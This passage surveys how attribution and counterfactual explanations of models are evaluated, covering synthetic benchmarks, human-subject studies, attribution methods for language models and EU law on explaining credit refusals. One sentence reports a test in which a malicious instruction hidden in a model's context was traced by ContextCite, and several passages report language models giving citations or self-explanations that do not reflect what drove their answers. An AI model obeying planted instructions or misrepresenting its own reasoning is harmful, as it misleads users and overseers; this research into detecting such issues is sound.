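Another approach is to set up a case where you know what the model relies on. Sarpong and Commey describe a test by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. You insert an artificial word into the training texts so that it reveals the label, train the classifier, and verify that it uses the word. This check is essential because a classifier may ignore an available shortcut. A good attribution method should then rank the word near the top. The test is narrow, since a method that finds a single inserted word may still miss a fault that involves word order or a combination of words.

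Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, test attributions on XAI-TRIS, a set of synthetic image problems. In the version they use, each 8 × 8-pixel image contains one or more shapes made of four blocks, such as a T or an L, on a noisy background. The shapes determine the label, so their pixels are the correct answer. The researchers compute precision, the share of the attribution's top-ranked pixels that lie in the shapes. They also compute the earth mover's distance, which measures how far you would have to move the attribution across the image to match the shapes.

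Clark and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods. Average precision was lower when neighbouring background pixels were correlated than when they were independent. They then applied whitening, a transformation that makes the pixels uncorrelated, and trained new models on the transformed images. Three of five transformations raised the average scores almost to the level for independent backgrounds, though the benefit varied between methods. On earlier XAI-TRIS tests, some attribution methods had performed worse than simple edge detectors, which don't use the model at all.

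### The suppressor variable

Why do correlated backgrounds cause trouble? Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give a two-feature example. Let s be the signal you want to predict and d some unrelated noise. The features are

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers s exactly. Its weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ seems to matter as much as x₁, although x₂ alone contains no information about s. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable. If s = 2 and d = 5, the features are 7 and 5, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros assigns them attributions of 7 and −5. A correlated background in an image works the same way, because the network can use the pixels around a shape to estimate and subtract the noise inside it.

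In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues treat the attribution to x₂ as an error. They propose that a feature should get importance only if it has a statistical association with the target, and argue that most uses of attributions rest on this assumption. In the diabetes example, breakfast is a suppressor, and a doctor who sees a large attribution for it may conclude that breakfast affects the disease or that the model is faulty. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from another feature.

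They add that removal tests can't detect the problem. If you set x₂ to zero in every case, the model returns s + d instead of s and its accuracy falls. Retraining without x₂ also lowers accuracy, because the new model can't remove the noise. A large attribution to x₂ therefore counts as faithful under both tests.

The reply is that the model does use x₂. If a faulty sensor reports x₂ as 6 instead of 5, the prediction drops from 2 to 1. An engineer who had read that x₂ was unimportant might stop maintaining the sensor. Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods try to identify the features a model uses, and that a developer may want exactly that list to prune the other features, but they argue that people need more than the list.

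The two sides are talking about different changes. If the real noise increases by 1, both features rise by 1 and the prediction stays the same, but if only the recorded value of x₂ increases, the prediction falls. Janzing and colleagues drew this distinction between a person's real features and the numbers entered into the program. The attribution to x₂ correctly describes the program, but it is an error to present it as a finding about the disease, the applicants or anything else outside the program.

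You can get the other kind of answer by computing each feature's covariance with the model's output instead of reading the weights. In the example, the output is s, which varies with x₁ but not with x₂, so x₁ gets all the importance. Gjølbye and colleagues extend this to nonlinear models with PatternLocal. It fits a local linear model, as LIME does, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among training cases near the input.

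It generally beat the other attribution methods on XAI-TRIS problems in which the label depended on a combination of shapes or the shapes moved and rotated. Edge detectors did as well or better, though, when moving shapes appeared on correlated backgrounds. The researchers also tuned every method against known answers, which aren't available for real models. The covariance has the opposite fault to the weights, because it gives importance to features the model doesn't use. In the loan data, it would give the contract as much importance as income.

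XAI-TRIS scores attributions against the pixels that carry information about the label, but a well-trained network also uses the background to remove noise. An attribution that correctly shows this use of the background gets a lower score. The benchmark is a good test for discovering which features are associated with an outcome, but the inserted-word test is better for learning what a network depends on.

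### A testing procedure

These results suggest the following order of work:

1. Write down the claim that the explanation has to support, and choose a measure that tests it, before you compute any scores.
2. If the claim involves a comparison, such as "compared with the average applicant", use that comparison as the baseline in both the attribution and the test. If it doesn't, run the test with several plausible baselines.
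3. Check the altered inputs. Run the model on a fully replaced input to see whether it still makes a confident prediction, and measure how far the altered inputs are from the training data.
4. Score a random ranking and, for images, an edge detector. A method that can't beat them has not shown that it describes the model.
5. Randomize the model's weights and discard any method whose attributions hardly change.
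6. Train a copy of the model with an inserted shortcut similar to the fault you are looking for, confirm that the copy uses it, and see whether the method finds it.
7. Tune the attribution method's settings on different cases from those you use for the final scores.

Stability needs separate checks. None of these scores measures whether explanations help people understand the model better, so testing that requires experiments with people.

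A report of the results should let someone else repeat the test and see which choices mattered. It should contain:

- the claim being tested, and the model output that the attribution explains
- the attribution method's baseline and settings
- the measure's formula, with the test's baseline or distribution of perturbations and the number of features removed or kept
- the number of cases, how you chose them, and how much the scores varied between them
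- the scores of the random ranking and of every method you tried
- the results for every baseline and measure you ran, including those that reverse the ranking

For f = a + 3b, the last item would mean reporting that b matters more than a when the baseline is zero, and that only a matters when the baseline is the average. Someone who read only one of these results could not know that the choice of baseline produced it.

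## Testing explanations with people

An attribution can do well on every computational test and still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers who test explanations with people mostly use four measures:

| Measure | What participants do | What a good result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predict the model's output for new cases | They have learned how the model behaves |
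| Decision accuracy | Make the decision itself, with or without the explanation | The explanation improves decisions |
| Reliance on wrong outputs | Decide cases that the model gets wrong | They still catch the model's mistakes |
| Satisfaction | Rate how clear, complete or convincing the explanation is | They like it |

### Satisfaction and trust

Satisfaction is the easiest of these to measure. A review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) found that much of the literature relies on questionnaires and interviews about satisfaction. But Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that most explanations, correct or not, make people more satisfied. If so, a satisfaction survey that compares a new method with no explanation will nearly always favour the new method.

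Measuring trust has a similar weakness. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but someone can trust a model more without getting any better at noticing when it is wrong.

Many researchers don't test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found such tests in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they checked only papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers from three machine learning conferences. By its count, 11% included user studies, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

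### Does a more faithful explanation help people more?

Two early studies of image classifiers found no clear link between automatic scores and usefulness. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to study a classifier's predictions and then predict its output for new images. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which avoids the problem in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky experiment, where the same students answered twice. On a similar wolf and husky task, people without explanations predicted about 62% of the outputs correctly, while people who had studied maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, predicted about 82%. But no attribution method helped on a set of photographs, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. Faithfulness scores didn't predict when a method would be useful.

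Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a classifier's labels were right. On images of many kinds of object, people with Grad-CAM maps were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. On dog breeds, the figures were 60.6% and 61.7%. The researchers also scored each map by its overlap with a hand-drawn box around the object, and these scores correlated poorly with participants' accuracy.

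Neither study isolated the effect of faithfulness, because the maps also differed in appearance and people can often recognize an object without help. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems by using artificial data. Its 200 participants saw irregular curves, each with an added peak (class A) or valley (class B) covering 15% of the curve's length. The rest of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find by eye. A heatmap that resembled an attribution showed participants where to look, but not which class the curve belonged to.

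The "AI" was simulated and always followed this rule, so the researchers knew the correct explanation. To make explanations less correct, they moved the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped with only 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. Participants predicted the AI's answer in 20 training trials with feedback and then in 20 test trials without it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

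| Correctness of the explanation | Average accuracy in the test | Participants who described the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Compared with fully correct explanations, accuracy was 14.6 points lower when explanations were 70% correct and 16.5 points lower when they were 55% correct. Both drops were statistically significant. At 85%, the estimated drop was 6.6 points, but the 95% interval runs from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the result is inconclusive and does not show that 85% is good enough.

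Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70%, because accuracy hardly fell from 70% to 55%. A steady decline fits the data about as well, since accuracy fell by similar amounts between 100% and 85% and between 85% and 70%. At 70%, most people were already close to guessing, so their accuracy couldn't fall much further.

Even fully correct explanations helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many others stayed near 50%. Only 12 of those 23 described the right rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two reported no pattern. Luck can't explain the nine, since a guesser has only a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without being able to put it into words. They would seem to understand the AI if an experimenter measured only their predictions,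 but not if the experimenter only asked them to explain it.

Participants' own ratings did not reliably indicate their accuracy. In the group with fully correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% in the group with 70% correct explanations and 37% in the group with 55% correct explanations. The ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when explanations were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise.

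Every group in the experiment saw a heatmap, so we can't tell whether a 70% correct explanation is worse than none. The experiment also measured correctness as overlap with a known region, so we can't convert a deletion or infidelity score into one of its four correctness levels.

### Ratings of counterfactuals

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared automatic scores for counterfactuals with people's ratings. They picked a varied sample of 85 counterfactuals from nearly 1,000 they had generated for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 of the 85 on whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The researchers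 also averaged these five ratings into one quality score.

They computed seven metrics:

- the number of changed features
- the distance from the original case
- the distance from the training data
- how unrelated the changed features are to one another
- how confidently two separate models assign the new class
- a trust score, which compares the distance to training cases of the new class with the distance to those of the nearest other class
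- how much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to the changed ones

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score. The correlation was 0.31, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six metrics had absolute correlations below 0.1. Some metrics correlated more strongly within individual datasets, with absolute correlations of 0.38 to 0.64 for mushrooms and 0.37 to 0.52 for obesity, but none correlated significantly for heart disease. One metric measures how unrelated the changed features are. It correlated with ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity, so you couldn't use it to choose counterfactuals for a new dataset.

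Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five types of predictive model. One type often failed to fit, and the other four did worse on average than guessing the mean rating. In one of the better cases, three metrics explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse. The 33% is probably too optimistic, since it was the best of many attempts on 25 counterfactuals.

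With 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and it had too little data to test combinations of seven metrics well. The ratings are also opinions, so a metric that doesn't match them might still predict how well people can use a counterfactual.

When a counterfactual serves as advice, people's preferences matter in their own right, because the applicant has to make the changes it suggests. In a pilot with 20 people, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, found that participants preferred the counterfactual chosen by distance in only 64% of cases. A model they built from a later study of how people choose predicted the preferred counterfactual 84% of the time.

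### Better decisions or more agreement

People who get a model's prediction and an explanation usually decide better than people who get neither, but most of the benefit comes from the prediction. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles and found that predictions with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, but by only 0.09 over predictions alone. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to predictions would raise it by 0.9 points.

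Even that estimate may be too high, because the added benefit of explanations was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The added benefit was 0.11 for attributions and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the difference between types of explanation was not significant.

Average accuracy can also hide a change in how people treat the model's mistakes. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. Without explanations, people accept 80% of its correct outputs and overrule 40% of its wrong ones, so they are right in 64% + 8% = 72% of cases. With explanations, they accept 90% and overrule 20%, which gives 72% + 4% = 76%. Their accuracy has improved, but they now catch half as many of the model's mistakes.

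Recent experiments with explanations in ordinary language found signs of this pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read explanations written by a language model agreed with 84.2% of correct predictions and recovered from 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw the model's probability instead agreed with 75.8% of correct predictions and recovered from 37.5% of wrong ones. Neither the explanations nor the probabilities significantly improved accuracy beyond the prediction alone. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

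In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with no measurable drop in how often people overruled wrong advice. But the 95% interval for that gain starts at zero, so the benefit may be tiny.

### The most an explanation could add

If an explanation doesn't improve decisions, it may be a bad explanation, or there may have been little left to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by calculating a ceiling. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the available information relates to the right answer. Let R(V) be that decision-maker's expected score after seeing information V. If X is the case file, Z the explanation, and A the decision a person makes with the file and the prediction but no explanation, then:

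- R(X) − R(∅) is the most that anyone could gain from the file, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is.
- R(X) − R(A) is the part of this that people's decisions don't yet capture.
- R(A, Z) − R(A) is what the explanation's own content could add to those decisions.

The researchers then compare these ceilings with the measured effect, which is the difference in average score between people with and without the explanation.

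Suppose loan officers who see a model's prediction get 74% of decisions right, and the best possible use of the applicants' files would get 80% right. An explanation can then raise the officers' accuracy by at most 6 percentage points, and one that raises it by 3 achieves half of the possible improvement. If the officers know things that aren't in the files, the maximum accuracy has to be recalculated to include that knowledge.

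The explanation doesn't appear in R(X) because software computes it from the file and the prediction. An ideal decision-maker who has both, and who knows how the model behaves, would gain nothing from it. Explanations can still help real people, who don't use all the information in front of them. A refused applicant also doesn't know how the model behaves, so a counterfactual can tell her something she couldn't have worked out from her own file.

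Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of what an ideal decision-maker could have gained from the reviews. Showing people LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar examples raised it by 8.

But heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised accuracy, by 7 points. The 95% intervals for the LIME and random heatmaps overlap, so most of the benefit may not have depended on which words LIME picked. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully or follow the model more often.

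In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four types of explanation changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. With one exception, people's own decisions already reflected almost all the information in the explanations, so researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot without explanations.

The ceilings are estimates. For texts and images, estimating them requires grouping similar cases first, and a different grouping can give a different ceiling. The method also requires a task with a known right answer.

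### A study that would settle the question

Suppose a bank wants to know whether SHAP values help its loan officers judge who will repay. It can test them on past loans, whose outcomes it knows, although the results may not carry over to the kinds of applicants it has always refused. It should first decide what improvement would be worthwhile, say 3 points, and run a pilot in which officers see only the file and the prediction. If the pilot results leave room for an improvement of less than 3 points, there is no reason to continue with that task.

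A bank testing SHAP explanations with its loan officers can randomly assign them to three groups. All officers see the applicant's file, the model's prediction and its confidence. One group also sees the applicant's SHAP values, another sees a chart that looks the same but shows a different applicant's values, and the third sees no chart. Each officer stays in one group, because people who have seen explanations may carry over what they learned.

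The loans should include enough of the model's mistakes to measure how often officers accept correct predictions and how often they overrule wrong ones. The bank can then weight these two rates by how often the model is right in practice. Afterwards, officers in every group predict the model's decisions for new applicants without seeing explanations, and describe the rule they think the model follows.

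If officers' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a study needs about 175 officers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. Detecting the average effect in Haag's analysis would take about 1,900, so a bank with fewer officers may have to recruit from other banks. The bank should publish its study plan in advance, including the rules for excluding participants, because Haag found that missing plans, late exclusions and unclear random assignment were common sources of possible bias.

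The SHAP values help if officers who see them make better decisions than both other groups. If those officers outperform only the group without a chart, the values themselves may add nothing. If the whole 95% interval for their gain over the group without a chart is below 3 points, the bank can conclude that the values don't help enough to be worthwhile. If the interval includes both zero and 3 points, the bank needs more participants.

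## Using these methods on language models

Suppose the bank gives a language model each applicant's whole file instead of three numbers. The file contains letters, bank statements and a credit report, about 100 sentences in total. The bank asks whether to grant the loan and why. The model generates a written answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Before the bank can compute an attribution, it has to decide what counts as a feature, how to leave one out, and which number to explain.

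### Turning text into features and a score

A feature can be a token, a sentence or a whole document. Long prompts contain thousands of tokens, so people often use sentences instead, but even 100 sentences form 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions.

Text also has no natural baseline, since there is no average sentence to put in place of a missing one. You can delete the sentence, replace it with a placeholder, or stop the model from attending to it, and each option defines a different value function. A file still reads like a file after half its sentences are deleted, but deleting half the words in a sentence may produce text unlike anything in the training data.

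The usual score is how probable the model's original answer is after the prompt changes. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give only 0.12. People therefore work with logarithms. To explain one sentence of a long answer, you compute the probability of that sentence given everything before it. The score depends on the exact wording, so it can fall because "declined" has become more probable than "refused", even though the decision is the same.

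Once these choices are made, the Shapley formula, KernelSHAP and the sampling guarantees apply as they do to a loan file. The shortcuts for linear models and trees don't apply, and every evaluation requires running the language model.

### Which passages led to the answer

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, made this affordable by assuming that only a few passages matter. Their method is close to LIME with sentences as components:

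1. Keep each sentence with probability 1/2 and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log odds, log(p/(1 − p)).
3. Repeat this n times.
4. Fit a linear model with a lasso, which sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attributions.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 results, but a lasso can if nearly all the weights are zero. That assumption is riskier in long conversations where the model also uses tools. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied the method to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 runs for each fit, and found that it returned only a few nonzero weights. If an answer draws on many sentences, such a fit will probably miss some of them.

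Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models and three datasets of summaries and questions. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attributions from attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. Like ContextCite, the tests delete sentences, which favours it over methods based on attention or gradients. In a security test, the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context, and ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time.

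Deleting one sentence at a time fails when two passages contain the same information. Suppose the applicant's debt appears in both the bank's records and the credit report. The log odds of a refusal are 2 if the input includes at least one of these documents and −2 if it includes neither. Deleting either document alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Fitting a linear model to the results of random deletions gives each document a weight of 2. This model correctly predicts that deleting both lowers the log odds by 4, but wrongly predicts that deleting one lowers them by 2.

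A language model can draw on its training as well as on retrieved passages, and deleting the passages doesn't remove what it learned in training. If an answer stays probable without any of the passages, the model may know it from training, but it may still have used the passages when they were there. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compare the model's internal activations with and without the context. This can reveal signs that the model saw the material in training, but they stress that it doesn't establish which source a particular answer used.

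The model's own citations may not show which passages led to its answer, because a cited passage can support a statement without having led to it. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss on one 8-billion-parameter model, in which shallow heuristics produced the citations alongside the process that produced the answer. Conversely, ContextCite can identify a passage that the model misread, even though the passage doesn't support the answer.

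ContextCite needs the probability of a given answer, which a closed commercial model may not provide. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) fits a second model to imitate the closed one and computes the attributions from the second model. The attributions are therefore reliable only to the extent that the second model matches the closed one.

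### Words that matter only together

A linear fit can't represent how words in a phrase change each other's meaning. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, but don't show that the two words make the sentence positive only as a pair.

SPEX writes the model's score as a sum over sets of words. Each set contributes a fixed amount, whose sign depends on whether an even or odd number of its words are masked. Suppose a two-word input scores +1 if both words are present or both are masked, and −1 if only one is present. The best linear fit gives both words zero weight and explains none of the variation, while a single term for the pair explains all of it.

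A hundred features form about 79 million sets of up to five. SPEX avoids trying them all by choosing its masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged messages. If only a few sets matter, the pattern of changes in the output identifies them. This takes about 20,000 runs for 100 features, and the method can handle about 1,000 features. It predicted the model's output under new random masks up to 20% more accurately than methods that score features separately.

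Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold with *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that important sets usually contain smaller important sets. Boosted trees find such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX trains trees to predict the language model's output from the masks, then computes the interactions from the trees. Keeping about 200 terms was enough to preserve the trees' accuracy. On four datasets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15–25% more accurate than a lasso. These tests used 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n runs for n features, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for the bank's 100 sentences.

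SHAP did far worse on this measure in earlier tests, sometimes worse than always predicting the average output. The tests measure how well attributions predict the output when a random half of the text is missing. Shapley values aren't fitted to make this prediction, as a lasso is, so SHAP's poor results aren't evidence that its Shapley values were wrong.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also fits trees but computes their interactions exactly and much faster. It can then use sampling to estimate what the trees missed, as regression adjustment does for ordinary Shapley values. Across 54 datasets of tables, text, images and graphs, it had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude.

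However, the sampling correction can make interaction estimates worse. Thies and colleagues recommend it when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of features and k is the size of the largest interaction. For interactions of up to three among 100 sentences, the second condition requires far more than 10,000 runs. On a model that matches images with captions, with 60–72 features, using the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the result.

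The bank could reasonably start with a sparse linear fit using 32 to 64 runs, then check it on extra random deletions. If the fit predicts the effects of those deletions poorly, the answer may depend on interactions, and a tree-based method is worth the additional runs.

### SHAP on features inside the model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, so researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept.

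Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP identifies the features that affect the output. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model with only 124 million parameters, and sentences from film reviews. First they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the autoencoder's features whether a review is positive, and computed SHAP values for the probe. Then they raised each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The table gives rank correlations over 116 features:

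| Attribution | With the size of the effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, small neural network as probe | 0.28 | −0.16 |

None of the direction results for SHAP was statistically significant. On the neural network probe, integrated gradients and SHAP agreed more closely with each other than with the measured effects.

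The direction result for the linear probe is weaker evidence about SHAP than it seems. The researchers averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, using 100 other sentences as the background. For a linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between its means in the two samples. Both samples were drawn at random from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is largely due to chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.30 in the 2,000 sentences and 0.31 in the background, its average SHAP value is −0.02, and a different background sample could easily make it positive. By contrast, the effect of raising a feature on the probe's output has the same sign as the feature's weight.

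SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this cancellation. For the linear probe, the correlation between the SHAP values of features active in a sentence and the direction of the effect of removing them was 0.14, which is better than the average but still weak. One possible reason is that SHAP explained the probe, while the experiment changed GPT-2, which may not use the same features to choose its next word.

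The researchers also edited sentences so they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) instead uses interventions directly to learn which attention heads and other components to keep. It scored higher than integrated gradients on all ten tasks in the paper's comparison.

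### Editing a prompt to change the answer

A counterfactual for text is an edited prompt that leads to a different output. Algorithms typically find one by replacing key words and rerunning the model, or by having another language model propose edits. Checking an edit is as easy as it is for a loan file, but the exact solvers can't be used because there are too many possible texts to search for the closest one. Language models can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so you have to compare how often an answer occurs before and after the edit.

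*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an AI agent that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses and tests 5–15 edits to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misread a function that picks random numbers. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when the agent renamed them "a" and "b". An investigation costs about $1–2.

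They used these edits to test three tools for reading a model's activations, including sparse autoencoders. A second AI agent had to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate. One tool describes activations in words. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The agent couldn't run the edits itself, so the result doesn't cover methods that intervene on the model.

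### Asking the model what would change its answer

One can also ask a language model directly for a counterfactual. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested this approach by having a model classify a text, edit the text to flip the label, and then classify the edited version.

When a language model edits an input to change its own answer, the edit should be tested in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked models to predict people's incomes from census records and then edit the records to change the prediction. Llama 3.3 70B's edits produced the intended answer 67% of the time in a new conversation, but 99% of the time when the model could still see its earlier answer and the request for an edit. On school mathematics problems, where the edit had to produce a specific new number,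 most models succeeded less than 10% of the time.

On simpler tasks, larger models are better at editing a text so that their own label for it changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on classifying film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest model in each family changed its own label with 4–51% of its edits, depending on the task, and the largest with 87–94%. Asking a model to name the decisive words first and then change only those usually made the edits smaller and closer to the words people had marked as important, but often made them less likely to change the label. For the largest model on film reviews, the success rate fell from 94% to 83%.

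Anyone can make a bad review positive by rewriting enough of it, so a flipped label doesn't show that the model can predict where its own decision would change. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore used small tables with two to four features, written out as text. They ran each model on every possible combination of values, so they knew exactly which counterfactual was closest.

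| Result | Asked for a counterfactual | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that worked on income data, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Edits that were exactly the closest counterfactual, average over all data | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Average overshoot of OpenAI's o3 when its edit worked (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |

The overshoot is the extra distance beyond the closest counterfactual, as a share of the largest possible distance. When o3 was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of its answers gave the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. The small overshoots in the last column are based only on edits that worked, and those edits tended to be for cases already close to the boundary.

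Neither poor arithmetic nor an unstable decision boundary explains the failures. When asked to compare distances, o3 always picked the closest of four options. When the researchers reworded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91% of its failed edits failed with all 50 wordings. In the 30 reasoning traces they read from another model, it never tried to predict its own decision, and instructing it to do so raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%. These models are now old, but the study found no clear link between general ability and success, so newer models won't necessarily do better.

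Training may help more than prompting. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) and *Introspective Coupling* (2026) train models to state whether and how their answer would change if part of the prompt were missing. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on the measured results of their edits, and the models became better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to prompts from a source they hadn't trained on. A model's ordinary explanations may also be more useful than exact boundaries suggest. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that they help people or other models predict its answers to similar real cases.

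The bank can use a model's stated counterfactual as a starting point. Suppose the applicant would supposedly be approved with €20,000 more income and €10,000 more savings. The bank should raise the figures in her file by those amounts and run the model several times, each in a new conversation. If the runs consistently end in approval, the bank can undo or shrink one change at a time until any further reduction brings back the refusal. The bank will then have a tested counterfactual, though it may not be the smallest change that works.

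## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

After the bank has tested an explanation, it still has to decide what to write to the refused applicant. Lenders in the European Union and the United States have legal duties about what they tell applicants, but the rules don't require them to use SHAP or find the closest counterfactual. Lenders have to work out which methods provide what the law requires.

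### European law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person significantly affected by a decision that a computer makes without human involvement can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Normally they can also state their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The EU's highest court held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

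The main judgment on what the information must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing. An expert for the Vienna court thought she should get the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

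The Court of Justice held that the agency has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person affected can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because a person can't easily follow either. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges gave it as an example of what a court may accept and did not make it a general requirement.

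A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, Parliament and Council were still negotiating them in the summer of 2026.

Consumer credit now has a more specific rule, Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also state her own view and request a review. The article applies whenever the assessment "involves"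 automated processing, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off the score. The rejection letter must mention the automated processing, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

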